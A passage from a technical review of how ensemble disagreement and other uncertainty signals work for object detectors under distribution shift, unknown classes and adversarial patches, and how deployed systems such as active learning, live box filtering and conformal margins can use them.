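Suppose a team sets its cut-off at a disagreement of 0.15, where 5% of boxes are false positives on clear days. If that rate rises to 20% in fog, boxes at the cut-off are four times as likely to be wrong, even though disagreement may still rank the boxes just as well.

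Corrections fitted to confidence scores drift in this way. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) fitted several corrections for detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes in driving scenes, then applied them to corrupted versions of similar scenes. The table gives the calibration error (D-ECE, in per cent) before and after per-class isotonic regression.

| Detector | Familiar scenes | Corrupted scenes |
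|---|---|---|
| Camera-based | 8.6 → 3.0 | 13.0 → 7.4 |
| Laser-based | 15.5 → 1.9 | 22.5 → 7.1 |

The old correction was still much better than none, but the remaining error was two to four times as large as on familiar scenes. The box uncertainties also became less accurate. The team measured their error as the area between the curves for the stated and actual shares of true positions within each predicted range. A simple rescaling of the laser-based detector's learned variances reduced this error from 4.7% to 1.5% on familiar scenes, but only from 6.4% to 5.3% on corrupted ones.

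To fix this, they measure how closely the features behind each box resemble those of correctly detected training objects, and adjust the correction accordingly. When they fitted it on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, the camera-based detector's calibration error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary correction. On corrupted scenes, the error fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%.

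Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested an ensemble of six separately trained detectors on familiar scenes. For box positions, the ensemble's spread had an error of 28.9% with the camera-based detector, compared with 4.4% for learned variances. This measure would be 50% if the true position never fell within the stated range. The spread was mostly too narrow, which they attribute to crowded scenes, where the grouping step merges neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. But merging two cones should widen the spread, so errors that the members share may be a better explanation. Either way, a team can't treat this spread as a margin of error, even before the images change.

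Calibration can also get worse when accuracy barely changes. With the energy score, Harakeh and Waslander's three detectors lost less than 3 points of mAP between COCO and OpenImages photographs of the same categories, but the calibration error of their box distributions more than doubled. The error was still low, at no more than 0.017.

### Rejecting whole images

In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) object to tests of whether a single box is out-of-distribution, including Harakeh and Waslander's. Training images contain many unlabelled things, such as trees and signs, which a detector learns to ignore. If it puts a false box on a tree in a new image, it is unclear whether the tree counts as familiar or new. They also point out that these tests used only 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images.

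They instead test whether a detector can recognise that a whole image contains none of the classes it was trained on. Their general test applied COCO-trained detectors to 45,000 images of the same classes from another collection, corrupted copies of those images, and 110,000 images without any of the classes. A second test did the same for driving.

The team had to combine the uncertainties of many boxes into one value per image. Averaging one minus confidence over the three most certain boxes gave an AUROC of 94% to 95% for four detectors in the general test. Averaging over all boxes gave only 84% to 86%, because an image can have up to 100 boxes, and most of them are noise. Averaging box disagreement over an image may have the same problem.

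Learned box variances did worse than confidence. For a Faster R-CNN trained with the energy score, they reached an AUROC of 85% to 86%, compared with 94% for confidence. This is compatible with Harakeh and Waslander's finding that box uncertainty is highest on unfamiliar images, because a signal can be higher on average for one set of images and still separate the two sets less well than another signal. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the class output benefits from training on huge numbers of background candidates, which keeps it from assigning high confidence to everything. The box output is trained only on candidates that match an object.

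AUROC also varied with how unfamiliar the images were. It was above 99% for photographs of house numbers but only 84% to 86% for everyday scenes with other kinds of object, which are probably closer to what a deployed detector would process. Mixed scenes may be harder still. A street with three familiar cars and one unknown animal would look safe by this measure, because the cars supply the three most certain boxes.

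To choose a cut-off without using unfamiliar images, the team blanked out the labelled objects in COCO's validation images and treated the results as images to reject. With this cut-off, Faster R-CNN's balanced accuracy, which combines keeping familiar images with rejecting unfamiliar ones, was 87.7%, compared with 83.2% for a cut-off that keeps 95% of familiar images.

Their overall score combines this balanced accuracy with the quality of the detections on ordinary and corrupted images. The best detector in the general test scored only 43.5% despite a balanced accuracy of 88.9%, mostly because of missed, false and badly placed boxes. Its calibration error, which takes box position into account, rose only from 16.4% to 17.9% on corrupted images, a much smaller change than in the driving scenes of Beemelmanns and colleagues. This may be partly because the 16.4% was already measured on images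 outside COCO. The detector could also reject the most heavily corrupted images without penalty.

### Objects of unknown classes

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, also tested individual boxes but handled unlabelled objects differently. They treated 30 of COCO's 80 classes as unknown and removed every training image that contained one of them, so the detector could not learn to ignore those objects. An open-set error is then a box that fits an unknown object but gives it a known label. In one of their examples, a Faster R-CNN labelled sheep as cows and a horse, with confidences of 90% to 98%.

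The GMM-Det paper compared a single detector with five separately trained ones, using the entropy of the class probabilities to separate correct boxes from open-set errors. The table shows AUROC for Faster R-CNN. The paper's own method, GMM-Det, trains one detector to group its raw class outputs by class, then flags boxes whose outputs lie far from every group.

| Test images | One detector | Five detectors | GMM-Det |
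|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 5 unknown classes | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.931 |
| COCO, 30 unknown classes | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.924 |
| Objects held up to a robot's camera | 0.800 | 0.771 | 0.896 |

The ensemble barely improved on the single detector, and it did worse on the robot's images, which look least like the training photographs. Its members were trained on the same images and the same 50 classes, so they probably tend to match a sheep to the same nearest class. The ensemble helped somewhat more on Pascal VOC at a strict cut-off that let through only 5% of open-set errors, where it kept 55.0% of the correct boxes, compared with 48.7% for one detector.

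Miller and colleagues didn't test the spread of the boxes. That spread would probably do no better, because every open-set error in their test has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object.

Detectors draw no box around many unknown objects, so *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, counts overlooked objects as well as misnamed ones. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) presents a method for finding unknown objects. On the paper's hardest test set, the method found 39.2% of them, more than any other method compared.

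### Ranking boxes within the changed images

The clearest comparison of how much disagreement rises on damaged images and how well it still ranks errors comes from brain scans. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three separately trained networks that outline tumours, on 271 scans with artificial damage. Disagreement between the networks rose by about 23% under severe uneven brightness and 31% under severe blur, several times as much as the uncertainty of a single network. Disagreement was almost as good at finding wrongly labelled points in the damaged scans, with its AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. However, the damage reduced the accuracy of the outlines only a little.

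The evidence for detectors is mixed. Oksuz and colleagues sorted the images of familiar classes from the second collection by uncertainty and found that accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose, so confidence still ranked whole images from a new source. In netidee's test on driving images with fog, rain and other changes, plain confidence ranked boxes better than disagreement between duplicated parts of a detector did. Neither test measured how well the spread of a full ensemble's boxes ranks localisation error on shifted images.

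Disagreement should therefore rise on changed images as long as some members still find the objects, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that it rises as fast as error. Ranking boxes by disagreement may still work on mildly damaged images. A team that needs the ranking to work in fog or in a new city has to label some images from those conditions and test it on them.

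## Can an attack make the whole ensemble agree on a wrong box?

An adversarial input is an image or physical object that someone has altered to make a neural network fail. Digital attacks change the pixels of an image file, often too slightly for a person to notice. Physical attacks add something to the scene, such as a printed patch on a stop sign, and have to work through a real camera at different distances and in different light.

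Disagreement between ensemble members may reveal an attack that fools only one of them, but it can't detect an attack that fools them all in the same way. The protection an ensemble gives therefore depends on how often a single input fools every member.

### Four effects of an attack

| Effect | The attack fools one of five members | The attack fools all five |
|---|---|---|
| An object disappears | The other four boxes keep their usual spread, and only the number of boxes drops | There are no boxes to compare |
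| A phantom object appears | One member returns a box on nothing, and a single box has zero spread | Five boxes on nothing, with low disagreement if they coincide |
| A box moves | Disagreement rises, or the box starts its own group if it moves too far to match | Low disagreement if all the boxes move the same way |
| The class changes | A second group with another label, if grouping requires matching labels | Five boxes with the usual spread and the same wrong label |

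When the attack fools one member, only a moved box shows up in the spread. The other three effects show up in the number of members that found the object or in the labels.

Even for a moved box, disagreement doesn't keep rising as the attack fools more members. Suppose five members all place a 10-pixel square correctly, then an attack shifts some of their boxes 3 pixels to the right. The merged box is the plain average, and the matching threshold is 0.5.

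| Boxes shifted | Box disagreement | IoU variance | Localisation error of the merged box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

Disagreement between the boxes is highest when the attack shifts two or three of them and zero when it shifts all five, which is when the error is largest. IoU variance is a worse signal. It drops by a factor of six when the attack shifts two boxes instead of one, because the shifted and unshifted boxes are then at similar distances from the average. An alarm set at a variance of 0.01 would miss the attack when it shifts two, three or five boxes.

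A brief search found no study that measures IoU variance, or any other spread of box positions, in an ensemble under attack. The available evidence comes from attack success rates on separate detectors, disagreement about whether an object exists, and studies of classifiers.

### How often does one attack fool several detectors?

An attack transfers if an input prepared for one model also fools another. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) explains that transfer lets attackers target a system whose inner workings they don't know. In an ensemble, transfer means that an input prepared for one member can fool the others too.

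Digital attacks can transfer very well from one detector to another. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) tested other detectors on Pascal VOC photographs altered to fool YOLOv8x. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 84.4% on RetinaNet and 73.6% on a detector based on Swin Transformer. An older attack succeeded only 16.2% of the time in the same test.

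The attack's success rate on each detector doesn't show how often all three fail together. If the rates were measured on the same images, all three failed together on between 38% and 74% of them. If the detectors' failures were independent, the share would be 50%.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested patches on seven versions of YOLO and one Faster R-CNN. They digitally added the patches to people in photographs from INRIA and COCO. They treated each detector's output on the clean images as the truth, so every detector started with an mAP of 100. With the patches, mAP fell below 45 for every combination of the detector a patch was made for and the detector it was tested on. On INRIA, patches transferred between YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN lowered mAP to 10 in one direction and 32 in the other.

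Some of that drop may come from simply covering part of the person, since the comparison doesn't include a plain patch of the same size to rule this out. The paper also reports high success with printed patches worn by volunteers, but only at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres.

*Agent-OBJ* (2026) reports joint success, which is a more relevant measure for an ensemble. It placed an adversarial object in recorded driving scenes from nuScenes to fool two detectors at once, one that uses only the camera and one that combines several sensors. The same object still fooled both detectors in 53.7% of cases when the transformer-based DINO replaced YOLOv10x as the camera detector, and in 66.2% when the multi-sensor detector was replaced instead. Two detectors with different designs and sensors can therefore fail together in more than half of cases.

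Physical attacks on commercial cars have been much less successful. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models sold in the United States. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked (6.7%), though those two worked reliably. The average transfer rate in the original papers was 51.6%.

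Wang and colleagues found that the cars commonly remember a sign until they have passed it, so a hiding attack fails if the car detects the sign even once on the approach. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the cars' detectors resisted the attacks. The same memory makes phantom signs more dangerous, because a single false detection can persist until the car has passed the sign's apparent location.

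### Why checkpoints are probably more exposed

Checkpoints from one run should share more weaknesses than separately trained detectors, and many more than detectors of different designs. An attack exploits patterns that a network has learned to respond to, and late checkpoints have learned nearly the same patterns because they typically stay in one basin of the loss landscape. This is an inference for detectors, since the search found no test of whether attacks transfer between checkpoints.

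In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) directly tested whether attacks transfer between classifiers, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They tried attacks on the final network that had been prepared for its checkpoints from the previous three epochs, or for three networks trained from different random seeds. On both of their transfer measures, where 1 means equal damage to the two networks, each of the three checkpoints scored above 0.93, and the separately trained networks scored lower.

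Zheng and colleagues used networks trained to resist attacks, with checkpoints only one to three epochs away from the final network. They note that weights change sharply early in training, so attacks on early checkpoints are mostly useless against later ones. Checkpoints 50 epochs apart may therefore share fewer weaknesses, though early ones tend to be less accurate.

*Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) adds indirect evidence from classifiers. On ImageNet, attacks that worked across several separate solutions transferred better to other networks than attacks that worked only around one solution. This suggests that networks near one solution share weaknesses that others lack. On CIFAR-10, however, one of the single-solution methods did better.

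There is some evidence in favour of late checkpoints. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble*, Wang (2021) combined copies of small classifiers from the last few training steps and reported accuracy gains of 5% to 30% under two simple attacks. But the number of copies made almost no difference. If the copies had different weaknesses, adding more should have helped, so the gain may come from smoothing out the last training steps instead. Wang measured accuracy, not whether the copies disagreed when they were wrong.

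*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence for self-driving cars, provides the closest evidence on detectors. It makes ten versions of one pre-trained YOLO by making different small changes to its weights. Like checkpoints, these versions share most of what they have learned. The team tested them on COCO images of stop signs with a digitally added patch. An attack counted as successful if the system missed the sign, gave it the wrong class or placed its box badly.

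The system kept every box that any version found, apart from duplicates, so an attack generally had to fool all ten. The attack succeeded on 72.8% of the images against the original detector alone and on 70.5% against the ten versions together. Training the versions to have different weights lowered the success rate only to 61.3%.

### Disagreement as a sign of attack

Ensembles can serve as a defence because fooling several detectors should be harder than fooling one. Chow and Liu used detector fusion this way in "Robust object detection fusion against deception", which *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) cites among earlier work on varied ensembles. Other defences treat disagreement between detectors as a sign of attack. *X-Detect* (2023), designed for shops, compares the main detector's label for an object with the labels from two detectors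 that process the scene differently, and raises an alert if they don't match.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which looks for attacks that hide objects from a detector. A second model marks regions that show signs of an object, and the system raises an alert if the ordinary detector has no box to account for one of them. This addresses the main weakness of box disagreement, because the comparison still works when the ordinary detector returns no boxes.

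Wu and colleagues tested disagreement between ensemble members most directly. Since different weights helped so little, they also rearranged the pixels within small blocks of the image, differently for each member, and trained each member on its own version. Attack success on the stop signs fell from 61.3% to 19.5%. But the ensemble kept every member's boxes, including the false positives, and mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on clean images fell from 0.562 for the original detector to 0.424.

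They used disagreement to recover the lost accuracy. At each candidate position, the system computes the variance of the members' objectness scores, which estimate whether any object is there. It keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps less confident boxes only if they are among the ten positions with the highest variance. It then merges these boxes with the original detector's. This raised mAP to 0.541, while attack success stayed at 19.5%.

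The method works because ordinary false positives tend to appear consistently across members, whereas some members detect an attacked stop sign and others miss it. A system that used disagreement in the usual way, to discard boxes, would discard the ones that reveal the hidden stop sign, and the attack would succeed.

Wu and colleagues also drove towards a real stop sign with a printed patch. The undefended detector failed to detect the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres away and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. With the defence, the average failure rate was 2.5%. In a separate third-party test, with a wide-angle camera on a car moving at 20 km/h, the defence reduced the failure rate from 76% to 31% for one patch and from 72% to 22% for another.

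These results concern disagreement about whether an object exists, not where its edges are. They don't cover phantom objects, which Wu and colleagues exclude. The selection rule could make phantoms worse, because a phantom that only some members detect also has high variance. *APRICOT* (2019), which presents a collection of photographs of printed patches that create phantoms, tested dropout as a warning signal with Faster R-CNN. It used the variance of class predictions instead of boxes, and ordinary false positives made the results hard to interpret.

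### When the attacker knows about the defence

A defence based on uncertainty may work only until attackers adapt to it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues used the variance between dropout passes to detect altered images, and caught 96% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that kept the variance low. These got past the defence 98% of the time, but required much larger changes to the images.

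Defences for detectors have had similar problems. *SpaNN* (2025) tested several patch-detection systems against an attacker trying to evade detection. Two, Jedi-detect and Themis-detect, caught far fewer attacks than their original papers had reported for informed attackers, even though this attacker was targeting SpaNN. SpaNN itself held up better. As the attacker put more effort into hiding from it, the attack's effect on the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's ability to detect the attack.

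Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They gave attackers full knowledge of the defence except for the random numbers that generate new members for each frame. The best of these attacks succeeded on 25.7% of the stop-sign images, compared with 19.5% for attackers who knew only the original detector. When attackers also tried to reduce the variance of the objectness scores, their success rate was below 25.7% at every setting. Strongly emphasising low variance also made the patch less effective against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues conclude that hiding an object conflicts with making the members respond alike.

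That conflict disappears if the attack fools every member, because ten objectness scores near zero have almost no variance. The experiment therefore shows only that these attackers failed to fool them all. The variance attack was also prepared against only two stand-in detectors. With ten stand-ins, the simpler informed attack succeeded on only 22% of images even against the undefended detector, compared with 73% for the uninformed attack. A better search might find stronger attacks.

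A fixed ensemble would probably do worse against an informed attacker, since its five saved checkpoints don't change from frame to frame and use no secret random numbers. Combining detectors with different designs doesn't remove the problem either. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patches that target YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN together, and these lowered accuracy more than patches aimed at any two of the three. X-Detect, by contrast, is designed for an attacker who prepares a patch for one specific detection set-up.

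*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that making attacks transfer less between two classifiers isn't enough to make their ensemble robust. Each classifier also has to resist attacks on its own.

DetectorGuard has the strongest guarantee, a proof that it works for objects that pass a certification test, whatever the attacker knows. The proof covers only patches that hide objects and stay within stated limits, so it gives no guarantee against a box in the wrong place.

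### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may also leave the prediction alone and change only how certain it looks. Galil and El-Yaniv did this with ImageNet classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). Their attack makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident without changing any label, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice.

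The table shows the average error rate as the system rejects the least confident images, which is one minus AUARC. The attacker had no access to the target's weights and changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range.

| Target | What the attacker prepared for | Average error before (%) | Average error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | Other ResNet50 networks | 7.0 | 43.7 |
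| Five ResNet50 networks | Other ResNet50 networks | 6.4 | 27.9 |
| Five ResNet50 networks | Networks of other designs | 6.4 | 18.2 |

The ensemble resisted the attack better than a single network did, and larger ensembles did better than small ones. The attack also did less damage when the attacker had prepared it for networks of a different design, which fits the argument that similar models share weaknesses. Even so, the ensemble's average error almost tripled, while its accuracy stayed at 77.6%.

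Ledda and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, calling deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested. On CIFAR-10, their attacks reduced the variance between five separately trained networks to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. Accuracy didn't fall. When they mixed familiar images with attacked images of unfamiliar classes, the strongest attacks made the system reject the familiar ones first.

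The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv compared the ensemble with a single network and measured the ensemble's average confidence. Ledda and colleagues compared the ensemble with dropout and attacked the variance directly, with full knowledge of every member. Their study is more relevant to box disagreement, which, like variance, measures how much the members differ. They expect larger ensembles to be harder to manipulate.

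Such attacks don't always succeed. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an ordinary ensemble became more uncertain about unfamiliar photographs of house numbers as the attack grew stronger, but an ensemble trained to resist attacks became confident in wrong labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier work that proposed defences.

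Attackers can also push uncertainty up. Ledda and colleagues describe this threat but didn't test it. If a car slows down whenever its detectors disagree, an attacker could disrupt it just by making the boxes scatter, without hiding anything.

Galil and El-Yaniv suggest extending their attack to the variance of an ensemble's numerical outputs, which would include box coordinates, but they leave this to future work. Ledda and colleagues' segmentation examples hint at what might happen. With dropout on Pascal VOC images, an attack that directly minimized variance had little effect along object edges, while an attack that made the model label nearly the whole image as background removed the uncertainty everywhere, including at the edges. If detectors behave similarly, an attacker may find it easier to make every ensemble member miss an object than to make them all agree on the same wrong edge.

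## How can a deployed detector use the signal?

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how a system uses the signal. A wrong signal wastes some money when a team uses disagreement only to choose images to label, but it can lead a moving car's detector to discard the box around a pedestrian when the detector uses disagreement to delete boxes.

| Use | Cost of a wrong signal | Public evidence |
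|---|---|---|
| Choosing images to label | Labels that teach the detector little | A company's production system, and experiments |
| Filtering or flagging boxes live | A real object deleted, or a false one kept | Experiments |
| Handing a case to a person or a fallback | Needless interruptions, or no warning before a failure | Experiments |
| Comparing detector versions | A worse detector in every vehicle or robot | Experiments |

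### Choosing images to label

In active learning, a model helps choose which images people label next. Two groups in the car industry applied ensembles to this task in 2020. *Advanced Active Learning Strategies for Object Detection* (Schmidt, Rao and colleagues) proposed a consensus score that rates how well an ensemble's members agree on their detections. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues) described a production system that NVIDIA built for self-driving cars.

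NVIDIA's system scores class probabilities and ignores the overlap of boxes. At each position in the image, every ensemble member gives a probability pᵢ that an object of a certain class is centred there. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities and H is entropy, which peaks at a probability of 0.5, the score is

I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

If two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, the score is zero because the members agree. The image's score is the highest score anywhere in the image.

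The team started with 100,000 labelled images and used disagreement among six detectors to choose 200,000 more. The retrained detector reached a weighted mAP of 75.3, compared with 73.4 when the images were chosen at random. But choosing by the entropy of the class probabilities, which doesn't require an ensemble, gave 75.2. Choosing by disagreement also led to 29% more labelled boxes than choosing at random, so the extra labels may explain part of the gain.

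Haussmann and colleagues then compared the system with human experts. The experts and an ensemble of eight detectors each chose 19,000 of 2 million night-time images to improve the detection of people and bicycles. The table shows the gain in weighted mAP, in points, over the existing detector.

| Test images | Bicycles: experts / ensemble | People: experts / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| From both selections | 1.4 / 5.9 | 0.7 / 3.3 |
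| From the experts' selection only | 2.3 / 3.2 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

The first row favours the ensemble because half of the test images resemble the ones it chose for training. The second row favours the experts for the same reason, yet the ensemble did at least as well. Labelling times differed by less than 5%. These results are good evidence that disagreement can replace much of the manual searching, though the test did not compare either method with random selection.

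The benefit mostly disappears on small research datasets. *Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) compares ways of choosing COCO images to train an SSD detector. After two rounds of 1,000 images each, the detector reached an mAP of 30.0 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 with images chosen by an ensemble, and 30.3 with images chosen at random. One likely reason is that COCO's images had already been picked for their content, as Haussmann and colleagues point out, whereas raw recordings from cars contain many useless frames.

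Zhang and Gong's own method reached 31.5. It cuts out each predicted box, and a separate model predicts the label from those pixels without using the detector's confidence, so it can give a high score to an error the detector makes with high confidence. Like box disagreement, it can't score an object if the detector returns no box for it.

### Rare objects and hard objects

Labelling an uncertain object helps only if the detector can learn something from it. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi et al., 2022), a Waymo study, distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. Uncertainty about rare objects, such as oddly shaped trucks, is epistemic because the training data contains few of them. Uncertainty about hard objects, such as distant or mostly hidden cars, is aleatoric, so labelling more of them helps little.

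The Waymo team trained five detectors separately on laser scans and computed the variance of their confidence scores for each object, using a score of zero for any detector that missed it. Each selection method chose 1,268 tracks, where a track is one object followed through a recording. Vehicles more than 7 metres long stood in for rare objects.

| Tracks chosen by | Share of large vehicles | Average precision after retraining |
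|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.6% | 0.873 |
| Highest ensemble variance | 13.7% | 0.869 |
| Highest variance, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 0.886 |

The ensemble found large vehicles five times as often as random choice, but it also selected so many hard objects that the retrained detector was no better. Removing objects that had few laser points or were at least 50 metres away fixed this. Size is a crude measure of rarity, and *VLMine* (2024), which uses the same set-up, calls it "far from ideal". But the gain in average precision doesn't depend on that measure.

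The team also used the ground truth to choose objects on which the detector was wrong or unsure. This gave an average precision of only 0.865, so even a signal that tracked error perfectly might be a poor way to choose objects to label. Anyone who uses box disagreement to choose them should therefore check what kinds of objects it selects. If only a camera is available, they could leave out very small or heavily hidden objects, at the risk of losing some rare ones.

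More varied ensemble members may also help. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) uses members with different backbones, training objectives and samples of the data to choose what to annotate for a detector that estimates 3D boxes from single images. On KITTI, the detector was at least as accurate when trained with 60% of the annotations as with all of them.

### Running an ensemble in real time

Choosing images can take all night, but a detector in a car must produce its boxes before the next frame arrives. At 20 frames per second, it has 50 milliseconds per frame. A detector that takes 30 milliseconds is fast enough, but five run one after another take 150 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. Running them in parallel requires far more hardware. Sharing layers reduces the computation, but the ensemble members may then make more of the same errors.

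In *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, Meding, Bodin and colleagues spread the ensemble over time instead. The members take turns processing video frames, one member per frame, and the system averages their predictions over the sequence. The computation per frame is the same as for a single network.

The team, mostly from the driving-software company Zenseact, tested this on classifying traffic signs, not detecting them. Each input was a sequence of 11 small images that a tracker had already cropped around one sign. A sign counted as rare if its class had at most 500 training examples.

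| Method | Accuracy, all signs (%) | Accuracy, rare signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 94.85 | 87.42 |
| One network, all frames | 97.34 | 87.70 |
| Five networks taking turns | 97.60 | 89.53 |
| Five networks on every frame | 97.64 | 89.41 |

Having the networks take turns worked practically as well as running the full ensemble. For signs in general, however, most of the improvement came from using more frames. Using five networks added only about 0.3 points overall but helped more with rare signs.

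The entropy of the averaged predictions was also about as good as the full ensemble's at recognising unfamiliar signs. Much of the advantage over a single network disappeared once the team rescaled every method's probabilities using separate labelled images.

Box disagreement is harder to measure when ensemble members run on different frames, because objects move. If a box 10 pixels wide moves 2 pixels to the right between frames, and one member places it perfectly in the first frame and another does so in the second, their boxes have an IoU of only 0.67. The system would have to predict the movement and subtract it, and any error in that prediction would look like disagreement. For future work on 3D detection, Meding and colleagues suggest a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position from its earlier movement.

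The method also has a delay, since five members running at 15 frames per second take a third of a second to each process the object once. It uses more memory too, because the computer has to store all the members and probably keep at least two loaded at a time.

### Filtering out false boxes

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* tests filtering detections live with one detector instead of an ensemble. The method slightly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, runs the detector again and measures how much the confidence score and the box vary. The detector should still detect a real car in a slightly different colour, while a false detection is more likely to depend on details of the object's appearance.

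The test used YOLOv8x on 1,484 street images. The filter removes boxes whose combined variance in score and position exceeds a threshold.

| Confidence cut-off | Uncertainty threshold | Correct boxes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the variance filter removed 32% of the false positives and 5% of the correct boxes. In the last row, lowering the confidence cut-off to 0.01 and then filtering by variance kept 807 more correct boxes than the ordinary cut-off of 0.25, with slightly fewer false positives. Variance therefore added information that confidence alone did not provide.

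The size of that gain is less certain because the team tuned the weights for score and box variance on the test images. They gave the score three times the weight of the box. The average variances they report are too small for the thresholds in the table, so they probably rescaled the values first, and it is unclear how much the boxes contributed. The filter ran at only 5 frames per second on an Nvidia L4 graphics card, though a smaller detector would be faster.

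### How many alarms would be right?

Even a fairly good disagreement threshold can produce mostly false alarms, because correct boxes usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a detector returns 10,000 boxes, of which 5% are wrong, and the threshold flags 60% of the wrong boxes and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 300 wrong boxes and 950 correct ones, so 76% of the flagged boxes are false alarms.

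| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct boxes | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All boxes | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

Only 300 of the 1,250 alarms (24%) are right. For half the alarms to be right at the same catch rate, the threshold could flag at most about 3% of the correct boxes.

Whether 24% is good enough depends on how the flagged boxes are used. Someone checking labels would find an error in about one of every four flagged boxes, compared with one in 20 without the threshold, which saves a lot of work. A filter that deleted every flagged box would remove 950 correct boxes along with 300 wrong ones. Where missing an object is dangerous, it is safer to keep the box and pass the warning to the planning software, which can then, for example, leave more room around the object.

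A car can't treat every alarm as an emergency. At 10 boxes per frame and 10 frames per second, the detector would produce these 10,000 boxes in 100 seconds and raise more than 12 alarms per second. The car could respond only to alarms for objects in its path, or only to alarms that persist over several frames. Requiring three in a row would reduce the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% if false alarms were independent between frames, but neighbouring frames look alike, so the real reduction would be smaller. Waiting for three frames would also delay true warnings.

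The share of alarms that are right changes with the error rate. If 20% of the boxes were wrong and the threshold still caught 60% of them and flagged 10% of the correct ones, 60% of the alarms would be right. But the conditions that cause more errors, such as fog, can also change the shares of wrong and correct boxes that the threshold flags.

A system that hands over to a person or a fallback also needs a way to catch objects that no ensemble member detects. A fallback that starts only when detectors disagree would have stayed off on the drive where all five of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed the stop sign. An independent source, such as a different sensor or a map that shows the sign, could trigger the handover instead. There seems to be no public account of a deployed product that hands over control because an ensemble's boxes disagree.

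### From spread to a margin of error

For a robot gripper or a braking system, a margin around each box edge may be more useful than an alarm. An ensemble's raw spread is usually too narrow to serve as that margin. Conformal prediction uses labelled images to widen the spread until it covers a chosen share of the true boxes. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to detectors.

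The team sets aside labelled images that the detector has not trained on, called the calibration set, and matches the merged boxes to the ground truth at an IoU of at least 0.5. For each edge of a matched box, let x be the merged position, y the true position and s the standard deviation of the members' positions. The program computes the ratio

r = |x − y| / s

It then sorts the ratios from smallest to largest, separately for each class. For 90% coverage with n calibration boxes, it takes the ratio at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and calls it q. The interval for the same edge of a new box is

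x − q × s to x + q × s

With 99 calibration boxes, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If the new box comes from the same source as the calibration boxes, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q. If q is 4, an edge with a spread of 2 pixels gets a margin of 8 pixels on each side, and an edge with a spread of half a pixel gets a margin of 2 pixels.

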